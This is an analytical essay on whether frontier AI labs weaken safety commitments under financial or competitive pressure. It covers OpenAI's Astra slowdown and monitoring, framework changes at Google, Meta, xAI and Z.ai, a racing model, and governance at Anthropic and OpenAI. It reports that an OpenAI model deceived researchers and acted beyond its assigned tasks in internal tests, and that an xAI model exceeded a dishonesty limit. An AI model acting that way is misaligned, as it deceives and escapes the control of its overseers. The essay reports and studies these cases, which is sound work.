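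OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested smaller ones. Many other experiments with Astra also stopped until staff could move them to more secure systems, with priority given to safety research.

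The company also extended its monitoring, which had not previously covered every training run in which a model could use tools. Automated detectors now check each step of the model's output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered, and said the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

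These accounts of the costs are OpenAI's own, but the episode is still the best evidence in its record that a written safety rule can slow a leading lab. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. OpenAI did not invoke its competitor clause, although Anthropic had dropped its own pause pledge six months earlier.

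The slowdown also fits the learning explanation. OpenAI found that its monitoring had been too narrow and tightened it at considerable expense, which a company looking only for excuses to release models would not do. But OpenAI learned this from an accident, and the new standards were internal practice. The company said it would revise its framework to include them, but until it does, it could relax many of them without changing anything it has published.

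### OpenAI and Anthropic in September

At the start of September, about a month after its warning, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly. It had concluded that the model did reach the Critical threshold, and it at first limited the most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that OpenAI also warned customers that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop their tasks.

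Anthropic, by contrast, was advertising models that intervened less often. Customers had complained that its Fable and Mythos models refused too many legitimate requests, so it released new versions with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. Some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

Fewer interventions need not mean weaker protection. An 85% cut leaves 15 of every 100 earlier interventions. If no more than 15 of those 100 had involved real danger, better detectors could still catch them all, but if 30 had, the new system would miss at least half. Anthropic's percentages alone do not show which happened. The company had also started from a strict position. Its head of product management had described the June release of Mythos as "deliberately more conservative".

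Anthropic was closer to its listing than OpenAI was, so the contrast fits the idea that companies make their products easier to sell as a listing approaches. It fits less well with the idea that companies become more careful because they fear lawsuits from new shareholders, since that fear should have affected Anthropic first. However, OpenAI had just had a serious security incident, which could explain the difference on its own.

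### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected a major improvement in the model's ability to work without human help. But in internal tests the model tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

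Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

OpenAI announced that month that its newest model was not safe enough to sell, even though it was seeking money from investors and a better model would have helped its case. This conflicts with the theory that a shortage of cash weakens safety, under which OpenAI should have been loosening its standards.

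Sincere caution is a plausible reason. The model had a specific fault that resembled what had gone wrong that summer. The framework's capability thresholds did not clearly require OpenAI to withhold a model for misbehaving in this way, so it seems to have gone further than its published promises. That day OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should document their safeguards before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper described full safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, as a goal, so they do not yet bind the company.

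It is harder to tell whether OpenAI acted out of caution or because of government pressure. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). OpenAI told the White House about its August slowdown while officials were designing a process for evaluating models before release. It announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet the president (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Releasing a deceptive model that week would have made officials more likely to impose the rules OpenAI most wanted to avoid.

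Fear of liability before the listing is a weaker explanation. A well-publicised accident would have lowered OpenAI's share price and given investors grounds to sue. But by late September the company had ruled out a listing in 2026, so it had at least three months to recover from a bad release.

OpenAI also gave up little by skipping GPT-6.1 Astra. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before the announcement, so customers already had new products. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, roughly two to six weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra's planned release.

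OpenAI may not have had enough chips to profit from an October launch anyway. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for Astra was so high that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. OpenAI may therefore have lost little by delaying a model that would attract more customers.

Shelving the model is only modest evidence about OpenAI's future conduct because it cost the company little. It shows that OpenAI will give up a few weeks of sales when its own tests find a serious fault, which is evidence against the theory that labs always put revenue first. It is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if the same fault appeared in a model that it could not replace for a year. The August slowdown is better evidence because it affected the company's most important model and its largest training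 run, though the incident and the government's attention had given OpenAI unusually strong reasons to be careful.

Altman discussed a coordinated pause with OpenAI staff in September. In a later post, he and Brockman proposed that OpenAI and its rivals accept common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a lab holding back alone can lose ground. Anthropic used much the same argument to justify dropping its pause pledge. If OpenAI's revised framework makes the halt for Critical models depend on what other labs do, the company will have weakened the rule that slowed it down in August.

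## Testing the prediction across labs

OpenAI and Anthropic both depended on outside investors and competed for the same customers, so their records alone are not enough to tell whether labs weaken safety commitments because they are short of cash or because delay would put them behind competitors. Other labs' finances differ more. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division belong to two of the most profitable companies in the world, while xAI and China's Z.ai were losing a lot of money when their safety deadlines arrived. If labs weaken their promises mainly because they are short of cash, Google and Meta should have kept theirs better than the others.

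### Google

Google made an ethical promise to investors in its 2004 prospectus, which prominently featured its motto at the time, "Don't be evil". The Associated Press notes that the words were not legally binding. The founders told shareholders that the company would do good things for the world "even if we forgo some short term gains". The motto did not name anything Google would refuse to do, so nobody can say whether or when Google broke it.

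In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google made a more specific commitment by publishing a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It deleted the list on 4 February 2025, which moved the weapons ban from 0 to 4 on the severity scale. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika cited global competition for leadership in AI. Google's parent, Alphabet, reported an annual profit of about $100 billion the same day, so it was not short of cash. Google may have wanted the government as a customer, or it may have been following its rivals. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also gradually reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026.

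Google used its new freedom in 2026 to sign an AI deal with the Pentagon after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, describes fighting the deal from inside the company and reports that Hassabis insisted Google's AI principles "haven't changed". Turner left over such disputes and writes as a critic. Still, a lab with a rich parent accepted work that a lab dependent on investors had turned down, the opposite of what the cash theory predicts.

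Google also weakened its safety framework on 4 February 2025. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, if safeguards were not ready, the company would pause development "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests, as long as no model reached a dangerous capability level without suitable security. The security requirement was firm but the pause was optional, although the commitment is usually quoted as a promise to pause. An assessor who grades the security requirement would start at 0, while one who grades only the pause would start at 3.

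Google had aimed to implement that version by early 2025, so the firmer wording may never have applied to a model. In the replacement, Google DeepMind (2025) made the hold optional and added a clause about competitors, under which its own adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

In September 2025, Google removed the optional hold and moved the comparison with rivals into its test for accepting a risk. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), the company may count a release as acceptable partly because other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards. It may also accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what others use for similar models. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced several additions, including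 a threshold for harmful manipulation, but did not mention the removal of the hold.

Google has twice released a model before publishing safety documents for it. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model in late March 2025 and published the model card, a summary of its tests and limits, about three weeks later. In February 2026 it upgraded Gemini's Deep Think mode and cited an older model's evaluations. Gallagher adds that Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later with its own model card, which suggested that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on a new model.

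Google's next revision made such a decision easier to defend. Version 3.0 called for a new risk assessment if an updated model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published two months after the Deep Think upgrade, adds a second condition: Google must also believe that the improvement could materially undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. This move from 0 to 3 has attracted little attention. Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* (2026) summarises the change log, which describes the revisions to this process only as more detail.

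The same revision also tightened some rules. Google added "tracked" capability levels, which trigger safeguards before a model becomes severely dangerous, and raised the recommended security for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the new standard adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Anthropic had narrowed its own protection against insiders a year earlier. Google can more easily afford the extra security, but it had no obvious obligation to add it, so the change is evidence for the learning explanation.

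On 30 September 2026 Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A restricted release costs Google less than a pause would, because Google can keep developing the model and let selected users try it, but Google still gives up sales to everyone else.

Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google is moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division. Critics fear the team will lose independence and access to the researchers' work. Google had not promised to keep the team where it was, so the move does not count as weakening a commitment, though such organisational changes could matter later.

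### Meta

Meta put a financial limit on the security promise in its first framework. In February 2025 it promised to stop developing any model that reached its critical threshold, but to protect such a model from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta decides what is commercially practicable, so the security promise started at grade 3. The promise to stop development was firm until Meta removed it in April 2026.

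Meta earned about $60 billion in 2025, so it could have afforded a long pause, but it had fallen behind other labs. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed developers that year, and it then spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI as part of an effort to catch up. Because Meta earns most of its money from advertising, delaying a model would cost it little revenue at first. The delay would do more harm to its ability to compete for researchers and users.

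Part of the change may also reflect a different way of releasing models. Meta used to publish its model weights, and "do not release" was a sensible rule for those models because Meta cannot add safeguards to other people's copies. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company would have to be careful about what it published. If Meta keeps a model on its own servers, it can add safeguards later, so "deploy with mitigations" becomes workable. But a different release method does not explain why Meta also dropped its promise to stop development, which did not depend on how it released the model.

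### xAI

xAI began as a benefit corporation under Nevada law. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had given up that status by May 2024, the same month in which it announced a $6 billion funding round. There is no public evidence that investors asked for the change, but the timing resembles OpenAI's restructuring, for which investors had set a deadline. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its founding mission.

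By mid-2025 xAI was the clearest case of a lab that needed money. Bloomberg reported in June that xAI was burning about $1 billion a month. Soon afterwards the company raised $10 billion in debt and equity, enough for about ten months at that rate.

xAI's safety record that year was poor. The draft framework that it published in February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, and the full version was six months late. A shortage of cash is a weak explanation for the delay, because a framework costs a few people's time and xAI was spending billions on chips. The company more likely gave the work a low priority. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence in 2026 that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

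A week after publishing the full framework, xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's limit on dishonesty. Gallagher reports that a later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49% on the same test, just under the 50% limit. One such score could be luck, but it also resembles the results of companies that only just meet their earnings forecasts.

xAI's takeover by SpaceX in February 2026 offers a rough test of the cash theory, because it gave the lab a richer parent. The Future of Life Institute's evidence runs to 3 June and shows no improvement. xAI's overall grade fell from a D to an F, and its newest framework still dated from August 2025 and named nobody responsible for deciding whether to release a model. However, the company did not answer the institute's survey, and four months is a short time to build a safety team. The evidence also predates SpaceX's own listing later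 that month, so it cannot show how xAI behaves with public shareholders.

### Z.ai

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and raised about $560 million. It needed the money because it had lost about 2.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, on revenue of 190 million yuan.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Z.ai promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It missed that deadline and still had not published one by mid-2026. It has also signed a set of Chinese industry commitments, which ask companies to appoint a leader for AI safety and to test their systems' security regularly. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had an internal strategy for extreme risks and a safety centre with more than ten technical staff.

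Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Z.ai has published no thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of its models has crossed one. Google, Meta and Anthropic made the same promise, and they arguably broke their word to the governments in Seoul as well when they removed requirements to halt from their own frameworks.

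Z.ai's failure to publish a framework is hard to blame on a shortage of cash, for the same reason that xAI's delay is. Chinese regulation is another possible explanation. The institute's reviewers criticised Z.ai for deferring entirely to government guidance, and a company that expects the state to set the rules has less reason to write its own.

### A model of racing labs

Economic theory gives a reason to expect close rivals to take more risks. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

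A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore overtakes if:

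s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e

To stay in front, the leader must keep its safety at or below Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, measured as a share of the capability a team would gain by skipping all precautions. The table shows the result when e = 0.5, meaning each team values a rival's safe victory at half its own.

| Lead (Δ) | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
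| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

The model does not include cash, so in it a rich team cuts its precautions as readily as a poor one. Adding teams can increase the danger. Giving teams better information about one another can also increase it, because a leader that is unsure of its lead has less reason to cut safety to an exact level.

Anthropic's current policy also makes the company's caution depend on Δ. The company promises to delay a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

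The model exaggerates the pressure on real labs because it assumes a single race with one winner. AI labs release new models every few weeks or months, so a lab that loses one round can win the next. Customers, regulators and staff can also punish a reckless lab before any disaster happens. The direction of the model's prediction is therefore more believable than its numbers.

### The combined record

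The table below lists dated cases since 2024 in which six labs weakened their safety commitments, along with notable occasions when a lab kept or strengthened a costly promise. It leaves out changes in legal form, such as xAI's, and the gradual relaxation of bans on military use at labs other than Google.

| Date | Company and event | Severity | Cash | Rivals | Listing or funding | Best explanation |
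|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI: safety team reportedly denied promised computing | 0 to 4 | Losing money, but able to raise more | Close | $6.6 billion round five months later | Scarce chips, possibly cash |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic: broad competitor clause | 2 to 3 | Not public | Close | $4 billion from Amazon a month later | Cost of delay |
| Feb 2025 | Google: ban on weapons deleted | 0 to 4 | Rich parent | Close | None | Lost sales, or copying rivals |
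| Feb 2025 | Google: hold becomes optional; competitor clause | 0 to 3 | Rich parent | Close | None | Cost of delay |
| Feb 2025 | xAI: framework six months late | 0 to 1 | Short | Close | $10 billion raised by July | Low priority, possibly cash |
| Feb 2025 | Z.ai: no framework by the deadline | 0 to 1, later 4 | Short | Close | Listed 11 months later | Low priority, possibly cash |
| Mar 2025 | Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card late | 0 to 1 | Rich parent | Close | None | Cost of delay |
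| Apr 2025 | OpenAI: competitor clause; persuasion dropped | 0 to 3 | Several years | Close | $40 billion round two weeks earlier | Cost of delay |
| May 2025 | Anthropic: some insiders left out of security standard | 0 to 2, disputed | Not public | Close | $3.5 billion round two months earlier | Learning or cost of delay |
| Aug 2025 | xAI: model released above honesty limit | 0 to 4, or 3 throughout | About a year | Close | $10 billion raised by July | Cash or cost of delay |
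| Sep 2025 | Google: optional hold removed | 3 to 4 for development | Rich parent | Close | None | Cost of delay |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI: disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 to 3, disputed | One to three years | Close | $122 billion round early in the year | Cost of delay |
| Feb 2026 | Google: Deep Think upgrade; retesting rule loosened in April | 0 to 3 | Rich parent | Close | None | Cost of delay |
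| Feb 2026 | Anthropic: pause pledge removed | 3 to 4, or 3 throughout | Several years | Close | $30 billion round that month; listed nine months later | Cost of delay and learning |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic: limits on surveillance and weapons **kept** | Stays at 0 | Several years | Close | As above | Conviction, or reputation |
| Apr 2026 | Meta: promise to stop development removed | 0 to 3 | Rich parent | Ahead of Meta | None | Cost of delay |
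| Apr 2026 | Google: security **strengthened** | Tightened | Rich parent | Close | None | Learning |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI: work on Astra **slowed** | Competitor clause not used | Several years | Close | Sought $30 billion a month later | Learning, or government pressure |
| Sep 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra **shelved** | Beyond its promises | Several years | Close | Seeking $30 billion | Learning, or government pressure |
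| Sep 2026 | Google: Gemini 4 Argon **withheld** | Kept | Rich parent | Close | None | Caution, or government pressure |

A shortage of cash could plausibly explain at most four of the 15 weakenings, and none of those four is a clear case. Google made five of the 15, more than any other lab, but its changes are easier to find because it publishes dated versions of its framework.

Counting the quarters in which each lab weakened a safety commitment gives a fairer comparison. From April 2024 through September 2026, the six labs had a combined 60 quarters and weakened at least one commitment in 13 of them. Google and Meta did so in four of their 20 quarters (20%), and the other four labs in nine of their 40 (22.5%). If financial pressure were the main cause, the gap between the two groups should be much wider.

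The earnings-target explanation predicts that listed companies will cut corners late in a quarter. Google and Meta began weakening their safety commitments on five separate dates, two of them in the last month of a quarter. Chance alone would give one or two. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on one of those two dates, six days before the quarter ended, but an experimental model could hardly have changed Alphabet's results in that time.

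The cost of delay is a plausible cause of 11 of the 15 weakenings, but that count is weak evidence that rivalry caused them. Competition was close in almost every row of the table, including those in which a lab kept its promise. Better evidence is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all wrote their rivals' behaviour into their policies.

### How little a small sample can prove

Even a large difference between labs may be due to chance when there are so few events. Suppose an assessor follows seven labs for two years, which gives 56 lab-quarters, and decides in advance which quarters count as pressured.

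| | Pressured quarters | Other quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening | 5 | 3 |
| No weakening | 15 | 33 |
| Total | 20 | 36 |
| Rate | 25% | 8% |

Labs in this invented example weaken their promises three times as often under pressure. To see how easily chance could produce this, imagine scattering the eight weakenings at random over the 56 quarters. The probability that exactly k of them land in the 20 pressured quarters is:

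P(k) = C(20, k) × C(36, 8 − k) ÷ C(56, 8)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The formula gives 7.8% for five weakenings, 1.7% for six and 0.2% for seven or eight. If pressure had no effect, at least five weakenings would therefore fall in the pressured group about 10% of the time.

The result also depends heavily on individual judgements. If the assessor moved one weakening from the other quarters to the pressured ones, the probability would fall from 10% to 2%, which most researchers would call significant. Moving one the other way would raise it to 30%. Several rows in the real table involve such disputes, including whether xAI's honesty limit ever applied to a coding model.

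A 10% result also doesn't show that pressure is harmless. In this example, the odds of a weakening are 3.7 times as high under pressure, but the usual 95% range runs from about 0.8 to 17, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

### Why more data would not be enough

The calculation assumes that each weakening is an independent event, but labs watch one another. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all adopted competitor clauses between October 2024 and April 2025. If Google and OpenAI were following Anthropic's example, those three rows are closer to one observation than to three. Restraint may also spread, since Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon two days after OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, though the White House was paying close attention to both at the time.

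Outside deadlines also lead labs to change their frameworks around the same time. Google's second framework and Meta's first both appeared the week before the Paris summit, and the Future of Life Institute notes that five labs published or updated frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. A company can loosen a written rule only when it rewrites it, so a legal deadline can lead several labs to weaken their rules at once even if their finances haven't changed.

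Financial pressure also varies too little for a useful comparison. Anthropic announced new investment in five of the six quarters from October 2024 to March 2026, so almost any change it made in that period would have fallen near a funding round. Suppose an assessor classed 50 of the 56 quarters in the example as pressured, and all eight weakenings fell in those 50. Every weakening would fit the theory, but chance alone would produce the same result 38% of the time. A useful test needs quarters in which a lab had plenty of money and no close rival, and there have been very few.

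An assessor who chooses the measure of pressure after seeing the results can nearly always find a pattern. For example, Anthropic was under pressure in February 2026 if the measure is a current funding round, but not if it is runway. If an assessor tried seven independent measures, each with a 10% chance of showing a false link, at least one would show a false link about half the time. Real measures overlap, which lowers that chance, but the assessor can raise it again by varying the dates, the severity grades and the list of labs.

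The labs that promised least are the hardest to fit into any such test. Z.ai has published so few commitments that it can hardly weaken one, so counting its ten quarters makes investor-backed labs look more reliable than they are. Without Z.ai, their rate of weakening commitments rises from 22.5% to 27%. DeepSeek also has no framework, so including it would lower the average in the same misleading way.

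Labs can also run out of strong promises to weaken. By April 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all weakened or removed their pause pledges, and the table contains no new weakening in the next five months. Labs may have become more careful, perhaps because of incidents or government attention, or they may have had fewer strong promises left. To tell these explanations apart, an assessor should count only the quarters in which a lab still had a firm promise it could break.

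## Legal and ownership barriers to abandoning a commitment

Labs with wealthy parent companies and labs that rely on investors weakened their safety commitments at about the same rate between 2024 and 2026. A forecaster therefore needs to know about more than a company's finances, including whether anyone can stop it from dropping a commitment. Trustees, directors, regulators and shareholders all have some power to do this, though often less than the company's description of its governance suggests.

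### Four questions about any barrier

An assessor should first establish who may act and what they may do. A regulator that can fine a company has a different power from a committee that can halt a release, although the company may call both "oversight". The assessor should then establish what these people will know and when, because someone who learns of a decision from a press release can only protest.

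Shareholders who try to enforce a barrier have to pay lawyers, and a trustee who blocks a popular product may lose the trust of the staff. Finally, someone can usually remove the barrier, and if the people it constrains can do so easily, it will last only as long as they want it to.

Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta and no outside body chooses its directors, so only the law can stop him from changing a policy. Control is more complicated at Anthropic and OpenAI because both gave power to people who are supposed to put the mission first.

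### Anthropic's seven directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one special share, Class T, which lets its trustees elect directors but pays them nothing. According to the Associated Press, the trust elects only three of the seven directors outright, so its majority depends on a fourth seat.

| Seats | Who chooses the director | Who can block the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The trust | Nobody, unless the trust itself is overruled |
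| 3 | Shareholders, among whom the founders have 50.1% of the votes | Nobody, if the founders agree |
| 1 | The trust nominates | The board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control |

The committee must also consent before the trust can remove the seventh director. Nasdaq's rules normally require independent directors on that committee, but they exempt a company if another body controls its board. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

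If the trust and the committee cannot agree, the seat may stay empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Jay Kreps, a director elected by the trust, resigned in May 2026 and that the trust had not replaced him by early October. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have had the deciding vote if the six remaining directors had split evenly. Anyone relying on the trust would need to check who occupies the seventh seat and who breaks ties under the current charter.

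Even a firm majority would give the trustees only indirect control. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. If executives weaken a safety policy, the trustees can advise against the change, or replace directors and hope the new ones reverse it. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that the trustees might be unable to remove a majority of directors.

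Trustees have better information than outsiders. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that trustees can request any information reasonably suited to their purpose, though Anthropic may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' secrets. Trustees also receive advance notice of certain major decisions, which according to loops included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. That right may not cover a decision to weaken a safety framework.

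The trust has one power that is more direct, approving some Risk Reports. That power comes from Anthropic's own policy, so the company could remove it in the next revision.

### The founders' share and the employees' shares

The seven co-founders vote through a company that holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters however many shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Their combined holdings were roughly a tenth of the company before the offering.

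At the first day's closing price, each founder's holding was worth about $23 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80%, which would leave each with almost $5 billion. A 1% fall in the share price would cost a founder about $230 million on paper, including $47 million of the part they intend to keep. The pledge reduces their financial interest in a quick release but does not remove it.

Control would also shift to outside investors if the founders disagreed. When most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. For example, if the founders were divided over a shareholder proposal to restore the pause pledge, and 60% of the public's votes went against it, 60% of the Class F votes would count against it too, and the proposal would fail.

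The Class F share disappears once the founders' voting company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL, the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. This would slow investors who wanted to replace the directors to end a costly promise, but it would equally protect directors who had already ended one from being replaced.

Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no economic value and carry votes only on limited matters. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described them as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Holders lose the shares if they join a rival, according to contracts filed with the prospectus (Rijo, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, 2026). A researcher who leaves for a competitor in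 protest at a weaker policy therefore also loses a vote.

The same contracts also give Anthropic a financial reason to abandon a safety commitment. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, which are redacted in the published version. If a long pause caused Anthropic to miss a target, it could lose access to funding just as its sales were suffering. Assessors would not find this risk in a governance chart, so they should read the financing agreements as well as the charter.

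### Who can overrule the trust

Accounts of how to overrule the trust differ, partly because the rules have changed. Morley and colleagues wrote that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent and that the required share would grow over time, but gave no percentage. In June, Gioino (2026) reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust and remove the directors it had appointed.

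Both accounts predate the Class F share. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. For the listed company, his account replaces the earlier two, and it changes who has the power. Public shareholders together hold 49.9% of the general vote, so they cannot win one while the founders are united. The exact threshold is in the trust agreement that Anthropic filed as an exhibit, and any amendment could change it.

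If Mowshowitz is right, the people the trust is supposed to check can remove it with the help of their staff. That help might be easy to get just after the trust had blocked an important product, because employees own ordinary shares too and the decision would be costing them money. But many of them joined because of the company's mission, and they would have to approve the trust's removal openly.

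### Whether the trust is strong enough

Morley and colleagues argue that Anthropic's trust arrangement suits a company whose founders believe that safety and commercial success depend on each other. The trustees have no financial stake, choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, so their fellow trustees review them often. The trust can be overridden because nobody has run one like it before and trustees can make mistakes. Anthropic regarded the trust as a modest experiment, and investors might not have funded the company if independent trustees could redirect it and investors had no recourse.

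These lawyers represented Anthropic, so one would expect them to favour their own design. But by their account, only the company and large, long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust agreement in court, which is a good reason to doubt the design. The people an unsafe model might harm could not sue the trustees for neglecting their purpose.

Critics have objected to the secrecy as well. Days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, described an opaque trust with enormous influence and undisclosed terms. By then, outsiders had been judging the trust as a safeguard for three years without being able to read its terms.

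Lichtenberg lists the trustees as a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat vacant. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Such people may be very good at noticing a conflict of interest, but they would need advice to judge whether a model's safeguards work.

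The trust existed when Anthropic added its competitor clause in 2024 and when the company removed the pause pledge in 2026, and both changes took effect. This does not settle the argument, because the trustees may have been too weak to object, or they may have agreed with Karnofsky that the old policy was badly designed. A change that the trustees publicly opposed would be a better test.

### OpenAI's foundation

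OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, looks stronger on paper because it appoints every director of the company. Its Safety and Security Committee can also stop a release. These powers come partly from the terms on which the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the October 2025 restructuring.

Under the terms, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. This duty is much stricter than the balancing of interests the law requires of an ordinary public benefit corporation. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings, so the committee can learn of a risky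 launch before it is public.

The committee's independence is less secure than its powers. The foundation chooses the committee, and Gioino reports that nearly all of the foundation's directors also serve on the company's board. The terms gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, were not company directors. Even if OpenAI fully complied, the same people could hold most of the seats on both boards. Someone who approved a launch as a company director would then have to support, as a foundation director, a committee that wanted to stop it.

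Unlike Anthropic's trust, OpenAI's foundation also has a large financial stake in the company. It owned about 26% after the restructuring, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and it plans to spend the money on good causes. A 1% fall in OpenAI's value would have cost it about $1.3 billion. The charity that founded the lender Compartamos had a similar conflict, and Compartamos kept its interest rates high for years.

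The terms are harder to remove than a promise in a framework because OpenAI cannot cancel them on its own. But the attorneys general could agree to change them. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes because its structure was making it difficult to go public. OpenAI has since postponed its listing and cut its fundraising target, so a request to change the terms would be an important warning.

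Nobody outside OpenAI yet knows whether the committee would overrule managers who wanted to launch a model. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems explained that the model had failed the company's standards. If managers and the committee agreed, the decision did not test the committee's power to overrule them.

### When strong guardians provoke investors

Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate at Harvard, argue in the 2026 paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that letting people override investors to protect a company's social goals can defeat its own purpose. They call these people "mission guardians" and found only three businesses that had given them this power: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

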